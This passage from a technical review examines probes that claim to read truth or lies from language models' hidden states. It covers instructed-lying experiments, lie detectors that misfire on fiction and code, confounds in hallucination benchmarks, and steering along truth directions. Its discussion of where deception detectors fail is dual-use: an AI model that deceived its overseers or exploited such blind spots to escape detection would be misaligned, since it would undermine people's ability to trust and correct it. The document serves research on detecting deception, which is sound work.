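The neutral prompt differs from the truthful prompt by several words, yet the average features under the two prompts were almost the same, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. The deceptive prompt caused a much larger shift, mostly between layers 10 and 16, so a change of wording alone is unlikely to explain it. But the truthful and neutral prompts also call for the same verdicts, while the deceptive prompt calls for the opposite ones. The shift could therefore reflect the meaning of the instruction, the reversal of the answer or deception.

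*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the label "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with the label "the model lied". If both instructions are equally common and the model lies at rate $d_{\text{honest}}$ under one and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ under the other, the labels agree at the rate

$$\tfrac12\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}})+d_{\text{deceptive}}\right].$$

The deceptive-instruction study reports verdicts for seven models. Counting every false verdict as a lie gives these figures for four of them on plain statements:

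| Model | False verdicts, truthful prompt | False verdicts, deceptive prompt | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 84% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 40% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 8% | 52% |

Mistral almost always told the truth under both prompts. If a plot of its hidden states showed two separate groups, one per prompt, both would consist almost entirely of true answers. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B followed the instruction to lie or tell the truth so consistently that a plot coloured by instruction would look nearly the same as one coloured by whether the model lied.

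Other researchers plotted both instructions together for Llama-2-7B-chat, using only scientific statements that the model judged correctly and confidently. They asked about each statement twice, once telling the model to answer honestly and once telling it to lie. On the PCA plots, the two instructions formed separate clusters from about layer 8 or 9, but true and false statements separated only around layer 13 or 14. The line from the mean of the true statements to the mean of the false ones at first pointed the same way under both instructions. Over the next few layers the two lines became perpendicular, and by about layer 19 they pointed in opposite directions.

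The early clusters almost certainly reflect the instruction. They appeared several layers before the plots showed any difference between true and false statements, and in models of every size, including Qwen-1.8B-chat, which never lied when told to.

The later reversal is more informative because it compares the same statements under two instructions. In Qwen-1.8B-chat, the two lines stayed nearly parallel to the last layer. The researchers suggest that larger models work out the truth and then invert it, which fits the order of events. The final direction could simply represent the coming word, however, and an open game of opposites would probably produce the same reversal. Several control prompts could narrow down the explanation:

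| Control prompt | What the lie group may reflect if the control joins it |
|---|---|
| A game in which everyone knows that "True" means false | Reversing the answer |
| A quoted instruction to lie, followed by a request for the correct answer | The words of the instruction |
| An odd but harmless persona, with correct answers | Any unusual instruction |
| A request to play a character who is wrong about the facts | Role-play |

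If none of these joined the lie group, the case for deception would be much stronger.

Under the deceptive prompt, Llama-3.1-8B still gave the correct verdict on about a tenth of the plain statements and a third of the negated ones. These correct answers could help test what the groups in the plot reflect, without any new prompts. They should fall among the honest answers if the groups reflect lying, and stay with the lies if the groups reflect the instruction to lie.

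*The Truth Was Never Gone* includes a control in which the inserted responses asserted nothing, so none could be a lie. Probes still separated the honest instructions from the deceptive ones. On the model's own responses, such probes did not rank actual lies consistently. Several well-known detectors also get their training labels from opposing instructions, so the problem affects more than a few plots. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier probes, including one whose training data places the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) includes a safeguard in its 23 pairs of prompts aimed at specific behaviours, seven of which are controls for behaviour that isn't deceptive.

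### A lie detector that reacts to fiction and code

A plot of only honest answers and lies does not show where other kinds of text would fall. One researcher built a detector for Mistral-7B by running PCA on the differences between the hidden states of paired honest and dishonest prompts. The detector worked on requests such as "Tell me a lie about the Eiffel Tower". It scored each token of the reply from 0 (dishonest) to 1 (honest), and about three-quarters of the time the scores were below 0.1 for lies and above 0.8 for facts.

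But the detector also reacted to harmless requests. It gave low honesty scores to fiction, correct reasoning and working code. A program to print "do as i say" ten times triggered it strongly, while the more familiar "hello world" version triggered it much less. It reacted when the answer to "Do you like dogs?" was "No" but not when it was "Yes". The researcher suspected that it was reacting to anything other than the recall of familiar facts.

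However, the detector's scores depended on more than the request. When Mistral ignored a request to fabricate something about Shakespeare's works and praised them accurately, the scores stayed high. The plots of instructed lies lack this comparison, although only two replies in the set of lie requests clearly provided it.

Adding pairs of fiction and lies to the training data, with the fiction labelled honest, stopped a logistic probe from reacting to fiction, but it still reacted to code and reasoning. Results also varied by model. A detector for Phi-3 hardly reacted to fiction or reasoning, but it missed invented answers to unanswerable questions, which the Mistral detector had caught. Before calling one side of a map "lying", a researcher should therefore add stories, code and ordinary denials in a third colour.

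### Right and wrong answers in four datasets

A wrong answer can follow the same prompt as a right one, so any clue to the label has to be in the answer. Aiersilan tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets of 400 items each, with the models compressed to four bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card. The models did not write any of the items they read.

| Dataset | Source of the false items | Best linear probe, AUROC |
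|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Wrong choices that mimic human errors | 0.904 to 0.915 |
| FEVER | Claims that Wikipedia refutes | 0.921 to 0.960 |
| HaluEval | Answers written by a language model | 0.997 to 0.998 |
| Synthetic | Facts with one wrong word | 0.998 to 1.000 |

The HaluEval score is suspiciously high. Aiersilan saved the hidden state of the last token, and that token alone could be enough to identify the label if the right answers tend to be short phrases and the wrong ones complete sentences.

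The entropy of the last token's attention in the first layer supports this suspicion. A model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, and the entropy is higher when attention is spread over more of them. On HaluEval, this measure had an AUROC of 0.941 for Llama, 0.902 for Mistral and 0.866 for Qwen. On the other datasets, none of three layers exceeded 0.774. HaluEval is the only one of the four datasets with a supporting passage in the prompt. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. A first layer could do that by matching repeated words, without any information about whether the answer is true.

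Duplicate items may also explain the near-perfect synthetic scores. Aiersilan generated the 400 items, half of them true, from 78 facts about 30 capitals, 20 chemical elements, 20 books and 8 planets. Unless the code worded the same fact in several ways, the 200 true items must include many exact copies. If the copies were spread evenly, a random split would leave more than 80 percent of the true test items with a copy in the training data, and a probe could score well by memorising them.

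### A separation score that picks the first layer

For the plots in the main text, Aiersilan used the layer where a probe did best. An appendix shows PCA and t-SNE maps for the remaining combinations of model and dataset. For these, Aiersilan chose the layer with the highest ratio of the distance between the two group means to the average spread within the groups. Aiersilan calls this ratio classifier-free, but calculating it still requires the labels.

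In six of the 12 combinations, the ratio was highest at layer 0, where the model has only looked up a fixed list of numbers for the token. That list doesn't depend on any earlier word, so it can't represent whether the answer is true. A layer-0 map of these items therefore shows only the answers' last tokens, and two answers that end in the same token land on the same spot.

Aiersilan notices the problem and writes that the layer-0 panels "reflect lexical rather than truthfulness separation". The two colours overlap heavily in most of these panels. But Aiersilan also writes that the ratio rises through the early layers in all 12 combinations and levels off where the probes do best, which cannot be right for the six combinations in which the ratio peaks at layer 0.

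The ratio is also a weak measure of separation. With random labels and $n$ items, the distance between the means is about $2/\sqrt{n}$ times the spread, so 400 items give a ratio of about 0.1 at any layer. A Cohen's d of 1.9 along one direction matches the AUROC of 0.914 for Llama on TruthfulQA. A real truth signal of that size would raise the ratio to about 0.21 if the hidden states varied equally in 100 directions, but only to 0.104 if they varied equally in all 4,096. Small differences in the ratio between layers may therefore have little to do with truth.

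### What the t-SNE map adds to the probe

Aiersilan also uses the t-SNE map for Qwen on TruthfulQA to rule out an artefact of the linear classifier, but the held-out AUROC of 0.915 had already ruled this out.

The map adds some evidence about which answers are neighbours. Each question supplies one right and one wrong answer, so the colours would have mixed if the dots had grouped by question. The groups match the colours instead, so right answers to different questions must have something in common in the hidden states.

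That common property could be truth or the style of the benchmark's correct answers. The gap between the groups does not show which it is, and on a t-SNE map it does not measure how strong the difference is. Aiersilan's PCA plots, which also show the colours separating, are better evidence that the difference is large compared with the other variation in this dataset. Neither kind of plot can replace a wording-only baseline, which the paper does not report.

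### Does a text score explain the results?

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue that faulty benchmarks explain much of the apparent progress in detecting hallucinations. They tested 22 methods on six datasets, and report that four of the datasets, including HaluEval and TruthfulQA, put both the right and the wrong answer in the prompt. A score that compares only the texts of the two answers reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical questions and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

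The score starts from a weighted word count for each answer, called tf-idf, in which rare words count for more. It is then the cosine between the two counts:

$$s=\cos\bigl(\mathrm{tfidf}(\text{wrong answer}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(\text{right answer})\bigr).$$

This formula gives the same score whichever answer the detector is judging. If a dataset contains both answers to every question, the two items from each question get the same score, and the AUROC must be exactly 0.5. The TruthfulQA set, with 817 right and 817 wrong answers, appears to be such a dataset, but its published AUROC is 0.69, so the formula does not explain the published numbers. If the code instead compares the answer under test with the right one, every right answer would score a perfect 1, and the AUROC would be close to 1 on TruthfulQA too, not 0.69.

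However the score is calculated, it needs the right answer as an input, while a wording-only baseline has to classify unfamiliar answers without it. The 0.98 therefore doesn't show that someone could recognise HaluEval's wrong answers from their wording alone.

The criticism also doesn't apply directly to Aiersilan, who gave the model one answer at a time rather than both together. According to *CHORD* (2026), each HaluEval question-answering item stores the passage, the question, the right answer and the hallucinated answer separately, so researchers decide what goes into the prompt.

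That decision and other details of the set-up may greatly affect the results. Both papers used TruthfulQA to test a linear probe on the last token of a four-bit Llama-3.1-8B, but Aiersilan reports an AUROC of 0.914 and Hussain and Kantarcioglu report 0.656. On HaluEval, the same type of probe scored 0.998 with Aiersilan's Llama and 0.54 with Hussain and Kantarcioglu's larger Llama-3.3-70B. A plot described as showing "HaluEval hidden states" therefore means little without the exact prompt.

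### When the answers are not in the prompt

The most direct evidence in *PARALLAX* comes from repeating a test on HaluEval. The researchers' own probe, DRIFT, which uses the changes in hidden states between layers, scored 0.96 with supplied answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. Lee, Seo and Lim had found a similar failure when they applied an axis from supplied answers to a model's own answers.

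Hussain and Kantarcioglu then tested the methods on two datasets of freely generated answers. On RAGTruth, where the answers should follow a source passage, nearly all methods scored between 0.39 and 0.57. On HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.915 with Llama-3.3-70B and the last-token probe scored 0.911. Both averaged 0.879 across 12 models. Several methods that don't train on labels did much worse, including two well-known ones that compare repeated answers, which scored 0.50 and 0.54.

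Supervised probes can therefore still separate right from wrong answers when the prompt contains no answer key. It is less certain how much of this separation goes beyond wording, because the paper's main results give the text score on HaluBench as 0.77, while one of its diagrams shows it near 0.50. The datasets also came with answers already written and labeled, so the 12 models were probably processing text that other models had written. If so, the 0.91 does not show that probes can detect a model's own errors from its hidden states.

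Other numbers in the paper conflict. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of checks and 0.64 in a table of transfers between datasets. On the medical questions, the corresponding scores are 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40. The general warning about prompts that contain the answers is sound, but another study needs to measure the size of the effect.

### Wrong answers tend to be longer

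*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how well answer length alone predicts errors. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answered three sets of questions, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. When the prompt included five example answers, wrong answers tended to be longer, so length predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.73. Averaging the length of ten answers to the same question raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.75. Some more elaborate detectors may partly measure length too. The scores of one detector based on hidden states had a correlation with length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral.

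The difference in length is even larger in some datasets. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) examined 15,443 pairs of answers to questions about financial filings, in which hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. The shortest hallucinated answer had 28 words, and half of the faithful answers had 25 or fewer. Labeling every answer under 28 words as faithful would therefore identify at least half of the faithful answers without mislabeling any hallucinated ones. A plot of hidden states could easily show a cluster containing only faithful answers because those answers are short.

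The labels themselves can also depend on length. Many papers mark an answer as correct if it overlaps enough with a reference answer, using a score called ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3. Suppose the reference is "1813" and the model answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813". One of the answer's 12 words matches, so its precision is 1/12 and its recall is 1. ROUGE-L combines them into

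$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{12}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{12}+1}=\frac{2}{13}\approx 0.15,$$

and the true answer becomes a red dot. With a one-word reference, this rule rejects every answer of six or more words. For Mistral on one question set, without examples in the prompt, length predicted the ROUGE labels with an AUROC of 0.934 but GPT-4o-mini's labels with only 0.634. A map coloured by ROUGE would therefore have been largely a map of length.

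The study also counts refusals as wrong answers. On one question set with example answers in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions, and these refusals made up more than a quarter of its "wrong" answers. Because refusals are worded alike, they could form a conspicuous red cluster that contains no false statements.

Answer length cannot account for probe scores above 0.9 on TruthfulQA, where Lee, Seo and Lim found that word count had an AUROC of 0.546. A direction that encoded only length would separate right from wrong answers no better than length itself does.

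Comparing right and wrong answers of similar length is a more direct check. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divided its items by length into four groups of equal size. Its detector's AUROC was between 0.955 and 0.980 in each group, whereas a detector that relied mainly on length would have done much worse in the groups with a narrower range of lengths. The AUROC fell to 0.865 among the longest tenth of items, but that estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 31 items. Researchers can check a plot the same way by drawing one map per length group and seeing whether the colours still separate.

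### Five layers for one label and 32 for the other

Sometimes the sampling of hidden states creates the confound. In *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies via Internal State Analysis*, Mao, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) gave models false claims with invented citations and recorded their hidden states as they replied. GPT-4.1 labelled the replies, although it had identified hallucinations on HaluEval with only 75.2 percent accuracy. The researchers kept the hidden states of five layers for each hallucinated reply, but of all 32 layers for every other reply.

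They chose the five layers separately for each reply, by how strongly attention in a layer correlated with GPT-4.1's judgement of which tokens were hallucinated. The dots under the two labels therefore come from different mixes of layers, and hidden states change greatly from layer to layer. If there are equally many replies of each kind, hallucinated replies supply 5 of every 37 dots, or 13.5 percent. Their share of a particular layer's dots is 0.8/1.8, or 44 percent, if 80 percent of them include that layer, but only about 2 percent if 2 percent of them do. Clusters that follow the layers could therefore differ this much in their share of hallucinated dots even if hallucination had no effect on the hidden states.

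The map seems to follow the layers. Mao and colleagues show a second copy of the plot, coloured by layer, beside the clusters. They attribute the map's horn shape to the way hidden states change from layer to layer. They saw no obvious pattern in the clusters, apart from a slightly higher hallucination rate in two of them.

Even that small difference is hard to interpret. The researchers chose the number of clusters that brought each cluster's hallucination rate closest to 0 or 100 percent on average. This method uses the hallucination labels and favours many small clusters, since a cluster of one dot always has a rate of 0 or 100 percent. Using the same layers for every reply, with a separate map for each layer, would remove the imbalance.

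## Experiments on what the separation reflects

Held-out tests can show that true and false statements differ inside a model, but not what the difference is or whether the model uses it. To find out, researchers have to change something and check whether the separation still follows truth. They have planted irrelevant words in prompts, trained classifiers on the text alone, applied truth directions to new kinds of statements, and altered hidden states while the model was running.

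### Irrelevant words that took over the plot

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced ways of finding truth in hidden states without labels for which texts are true. They start from pairs of texts, one true and one false, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". In the PCA version, the researcher centres the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, takes the difference between the hidden states in each pair and runs PCA on the differences. The sign of each pair's PC1 score divides the pairs into two classes. The idea was that a direction that clusters the examples well should have high variance, and PC1 often did line up with truth.

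In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods find truth or simply the most prominent difference between texts. In one experiment, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, pairs of texts containing the same movie review, one followed by a claim that its sentiment is positive and the other by a claim that it is negative. With an ordinary prompt, PCA and k-means (a standard clustering algorithm) identified the correct sentiment with high accuracy. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the other half. Accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50 percent), and both methods sorted the reviews by the added word instead. The PCA plot showed two prominent groups, one for each word, and a fainter split by sentiment.

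A more realistic version inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" at random. The methods classified examples by Alice's opinion, and the main groups on the plot also matched it. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt stated Alice's view several times. A classifier trained with labels worked well in all the experiments, so the hidden states still contained the right answer, but it was no longer what varied most.

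In another experiment, the prompt portrayed Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies. PCA and k-means still classified those texts accurately, but the accuracy figures did not reflect the four distinct clusters in the plot, which were divided by topic and by whether Alice would answer wrongly.

The prompt affected the separation even without a planted feature. On TruthfulQA, the PCA plot showed no separation between true and false with a plain prompt, but the separation was somewhat clearer when the prompt asked the model to interpret each question literally.

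### Why the added word does not cancel out

The Banana result is puzzling at first. Both texts in a pair end in the same word, so its effect should disappear when one hidden state is subtracted from the other. A simple model shows how it can survive. Write each hidden state as

$$x=\mu+s\,a+h\,b+t\,c+sh\,u+st\,v,$$

where $s$ is 1 if the text calls the review positive and −1 if it calls it negative, $h$ is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and $t$ is 1 if the review really is positive and −1 if it isn't. The product $st$ is 1 when the claim is correct, so $v$ is the truth direction. The vector $u$ is nonzero if the difference between "positive" and "negative" looks slightly different in the hidden state of "Banana" than in that of "Shed".

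Subtracting within a pair removes $\mu$, $b$ and $c$, which are the same in both texts. If the dataset is balanced, the centring removes $a$. That leaves

$$2(h\,u+t\,v).$$

If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, the variance is $4|u|^2$ along $u$ and $4|v|^2$ along $v$, so PC1 is the truth direction $v$ only if $v$ is longer than $u$. In the prompts about Alice, $sh$ is 1 whenever the claim repeats Alice's word. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their groups may reflect this repetition rather than a representation of what Alice believes.

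*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed to remedy this by clustering the pairs first and centring each cluster separately. Among the "Banana" pairs $h$ is always 1, so centring them on their own removes $u$ and leaves truth. But if a cluster contained only positive reviews, $t$ would be constant there and the centring would remove truth too.

The 2022 paper that proposed the PCA method also described a more basic weakness. A network could represent a feature with numbers ten times as large and multiply them by weights a tenth as large in the next layer. Its output would be the same, but the feature's variance would be 100 times as large. A feature's prominence on a PCA plot is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters to the model.

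### Subtler features and statements with no truth value

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of test with Llama-3.1-8B and less artificial features in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They used maths problems with one right and one wrong solution each, and added an irrelevant feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with the solution, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Most stayed within five points of their original accuracy when the feature was extra punctuation, and within two when it was a change of tense. Many irrelevant features therefore do little harm, and the damage seems to depend on how prominent the feature is to the model.

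Canavan and colleagues also used public political statements that have both a truth label and an unrelated label for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, all but one of the methods gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its truth. The exception was a method that combined many principal components. They also tried clustering and separate centring in a more limited set of tests, and did not think the results changed their conclusions.

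In another test that could be useful for plots, they mixed right and wrong maths solutions with political value judgements, which are neither true nor false in the same sense. A good truth score would put the value judgements in the middle, with little spread. Some methods separated right from wrong solutions in Llama-3.1-70B with an AUROC above 0.8, but under every method the value judgements contributed more than 40 percent of the variance in the scores, compared with the 50 percent that equal spread would have given. An axis can therefore separate true from false statements and still spread out statements to which truth doesn't apply.

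### What the wording alone can predict

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built wording-only baselines for the datasets of *The Geometry of Truth*. Garg compares every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that a chosen set of simple inputs can reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and a probe recovers the share

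$$U=\frac{\text{probe}-\text{floor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{floor}}.$$

A probe with an accuracy of 0.9 recovers 80 percent of the headroom if the floor is 0.5 and the ceiling is 1, but none if the floor is 0.9.

For true/false statements, Garg set the ceiling to 1, because a statement and the facts determine whether it is true. Garg took the floor from classifiers that used only words, pairs of neighbouring words and short strings of characters. On held-out city statements, the floor was 0.46, which is within sampling error of chance. It was 0.45 for negated city statements, 0.53 for company claims and 0.62 for the miscellaneous claims, but 0.99 for "larger than" statements and 0.97 for "smaller than" statements.

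The number comparisons are predictable because the numbers run only from 51 to 99. A "larger than" statement that ends in "than fifty-two" is almost always true, and one that ends in "than ninety-eight" is almost always false. A classifier can learn these patterns from the training statements without prior knowledge of numbers. High probe accuracy within these two datasets, or a clean split on an axis fitted to their labels, is therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth.

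Testing on a different dataset is more informative, because clues learned from one kind of wording often don't help with another. Garg trained the text classifiers on the same data as Marks and Tegmark's mean-difference probes and compared their accuracies:

| Training data | Test data | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
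| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities, plain only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the top row, the probes recovered 0.48 of the 0.51 headroom, or 94 percent. Number comparisons contain no Spanish, and their wording gives no clue to whether "fruta" means "goat". This is strong evidence that the probes detect something that number comparisons and translations share.

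In the bottom row, a small second number goes with true "larger than" statements but with false "smaller than" statements. A classifier that has learned to answer "true" when the second number is small therefore gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter model did almost as badly, so its "larger than" direction probably represented the order of the numbers rather than truth.

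The text classifiers behind Garg's floor have no information beyond their training statements, so they can't use the fact that "Beijing" and "China" often occur together. A floor of 0.46 for cities therefore rules out a pattern in the wording of the dataset, but not word associations that the language model learned from its own training text. The floors are also estimates, and a better text classifier could raise them.

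For a model's own answers, another model's hidden states provide a stronger baseline. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On standard tests, classifiers that used a different model's hidden states did about as well as those that used the model's own. The researchers suspect this is because models tend to get the same questions right. A split between right and wrong answers may therefore partly reflect which questions are easy for language models in general.

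### Applying a truth direction to other datasets

In an influential early transfer test, Levinstein and Herrmann reproduced a set of truth probes trained on plain statements and applied them to statements containing "not". Accuracy fell by roughly 20 percent, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025).

Marks and Tegmark found that training probes on statements together with their opposites helps them transfer to other datasets, because the reversing feature then largely cancels out of the average difference between true and false statements. Adding negated statements about cities to the training data mainly improved accuracy on negated translations. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved accuracy on other datasets, none of which compare numbers. Probes transferred better in the two larger LLaMA-2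 models than in the smallest. In both larger models, probes trained on the two kinds of number comparison exceeded 95 percent accuracy on the Spanish translations with all three training methods tested.

Canavan and colleagues tested a probe on material even less like its training data. They trained it on "larger than" statements and used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones, by scoring "yes" and "no" answers to a question about each sequence. The AUROC was 0.87 in Llama-3.1-70B but only 0.67 in the 8-billion-parameter version.

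Azizian and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion when they tested probes on a model's own answers. They used seven datasets of general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths questions, and had a language model judge whether each answer was correct. In the main results, they trained probes on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. Probes transferred well among three general-knowledge datasets but poorly between most other pairs. A probe trained on six datasets did much worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh, and a more complex network did no better.

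The researchers also made t-SNE maps of the hidden states. The dots grouped mainly by dataset, with some mixing among the general-knowledge questions, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. The researchers suggest that these clusters explain why the probes fail to transfer. But a cluster's position doesn't determine the direction of truth inside it. Adding the same vector to every hidden state in one dataset would move its cluster across the full space without changing the AUROC of any direction on that dataset, so two distant clusters could have exactly parallel truth directions.

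The probes' cosine similarities are more relevant evidence. Most were below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues loosely call near-orthogonal. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so many pairs may share a modest common component. Pairs with higher cosines tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

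### Three explanations for failed transfer

A failed transfer can mean that the original direction followed a confound, as the "larger than" probe probably did. A score far below chance is a strong sign of a confound whose relation to truth reversed in the new data, while a score near 0.5 is harder to interpret.

A model might also have several features that indicate a correct answer, rather than one. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found that their error detectors generalised only between tasks that require similar skills, and took this as evidence against a universal truthfulness feature. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, compared correctness directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA. In two small models, the directions were nearly orthogonal, with all cosines between −0.15 and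 0.15, but in a third model they were partly aligned.

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that some hallucinations had hidden states that largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while others formed separate clusters. They conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge. A detector that works on the hallucinations in separate clusters would fail on a dataset made up of those that overlap with correct answers.

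Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven datasets at once, and it was only slightly worse than seven separate probes. This result is compatible with either one shared truth direction or several different ones. If the seven truth directions were all perpendicular, their sum would still point partly along each of them and could separate every dataset. In fact, adding up the seven probes' weights worked about as well as joint training.

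The remaining explanation is that the directions are poorly estimated. Suppose two datasets have the same truth direction, with a gap of $D$ between the group means and independent noise of variance 1 in $m$ dimensions. If a researcher estimates the direction separately from $n$ statements in each dataset, the expected cosine between the two estimates is about

$$\frac{D^2}{D^2+4m/n}.$$

With a gap of 4, 4,096 dimensions and 400 statements, the cosine is 16/56.96, or 0.28. The two estimates would look like mostly different directions even though the true direction is the same, and each would still have an AUROC of about 0.93 on new statements. With noise in only 100 dimensions, the cosine would be 0.94.

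The best way to allow for estimation error is to compare two estimates from the same dataset. Lee, Seo and Lim did this with two halves of TruthfulQA. The axes from the two halves agreed far better than axes from different datasets, so estimation error was probably not the main reason axes from different datasets disagreed. Armstrong and colleagues used about 50 questions to estimate each direction, so estimation error probably accounts for some of their low cosines.

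Poor estimation explains low cosines more easily than it explains failed transfer. In the example, each estimate would work as well on the other dataset as on new statements from its own. It would do worse on the other dataset only if its errors lay along directions that vary more there. This can easily happen with templated statements. A dataset of number comparisons hardly varies in topic, so a probe trained on it could give topic some weight by accident, which could reduce its accuracy only on more varied text.

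### Changing the answer by shifting hidden states

Transfer tests don't show whether the model uses the direction. Marks and Tegmark tested this by changing hidden states while the model was running. Their prompt gave two Spanish translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, then a new translation to label. They added a vector $\theta$ to the hidden states at the end of the new statement when it was false, and subtracted it when it was true. The vector pointed along a probe's direction, and adding it to the average false statement in the probe's training data gave that statement the same score as the average true one.

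To measure the effect, let $P^+$ be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE for true statements, $P^-$ the same average for false statements, and $P^-_*$ the average for false statements after the shift. The effect is

$$\frac{P^-_*-P^-}{P^+-P^-}.$$

If true statements average 0.8 and false ones −0.6, and the shift raises the false ones to 0.5, the effect is 1.1/1.4, or 0.79. At 0 the shift does nothing. At 1 the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does genuinely true ones. A matching formula measures the opposite change. Some of the results were:

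| Data used to find the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, plain and negated | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
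| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Text with likely or unlikely endings | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Several of the directions almost completely reversed the model's labels for translations, even though they came from other datasets. This is much better evidence than any plot that the model uses these directions. The shift was applied at the end of the statement, before the prompt for a label, so later parts of the network must have used it to produce the label.

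High accuracy did not guarantee a large effect. Logistic regression and the mean difference classified the translations about equally well, but in the 13-billion-parameter model the directions they found from cities had effects of 0.13 and 0.77, respectively. The earlier example with two numbers, $a=t+e$ and $b=e$, shows how a direction can be good for reading a feature but poor for changing it. The best probe computes $a-b$ to cancel the noise, so its direction is $(1,-1)$. In the data, a change from false to true raises $a$ by 2 and doesn't change $b$. Shifting along the probe's direction until its score rises by the same amount raises $a$ by only 1 and also lowers $b$, which has nothing to do with truth.

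The bottom row of the table is the main reason for caution. Its directions came from the "likely" dataset, which contains no factual claims, and were poor at classifying truth. Yet in the smaller model their effect on false statements was 0.70, compared with 0.26 for the direction from both kinds of number comparison. Marks and Tegmark suggest this happened because true translations are also much more probable as text, but they list the result among the questions they could not answer.

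A successful shift therefore shows that the model uses some feature along the direction to label these statements. It doesn't show that this feature is truth, because the average difference between true and false statements includes every feature that differs between them. If the model relies on whether two words belong together, shifting that feature will also change its answer.

Negated translations could help show whether a direction represents truth or only that two words match. When the model processes "The Spanish word 'fruta' does not mean 'fruit'", adding a truth direction should push the answer towards TRUE, while adding a "these words match" direction should push it towards FALSE, or have no effect if the model has already taken the "not" into account. Even a clear result would apply only when the model is asked for a TRUE or FALSE label, because the model might use other information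 when it writes ordinary text.

### Truth, likelihood or coherence

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested these readings differently in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They used prompts and extra training, rather than shifting hidden states, to make models play historical characters, and then applied truth probes trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements. When Llama-3.3-70B plays Darwin, the false statement "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" becomes more likely to be said and fits the rest of the conversation better. The statement's score should therefore rise sharply if the probe measures likelihood or coherence, but not if it measures truth.

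The probe's scores are scaled so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. Training the model on 300 answers in character made it identify as the character 98 percent of the time, but raised the score of falsehoods from the character's era by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended such claims 14 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the probe doesn't simply measure how well a statement suits the character.

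The role still had some influence. With every method, falsehoods the character would have believed gained relative to other falsehoods on the same topics. With prompting and ordinary training, this happened for all 15 characters.

The scores also allow another interpretation. After training, the era's falsehoods averaged 0.43. Since they had risen by 0.05, they started at about 0.38, more than a third of the way from false to true. Statements that were accepted then and are still true averaged 0.86. The old falsehoods may score this high because they sound plausible, or because their wording differs from that of the statements used to train the probe.

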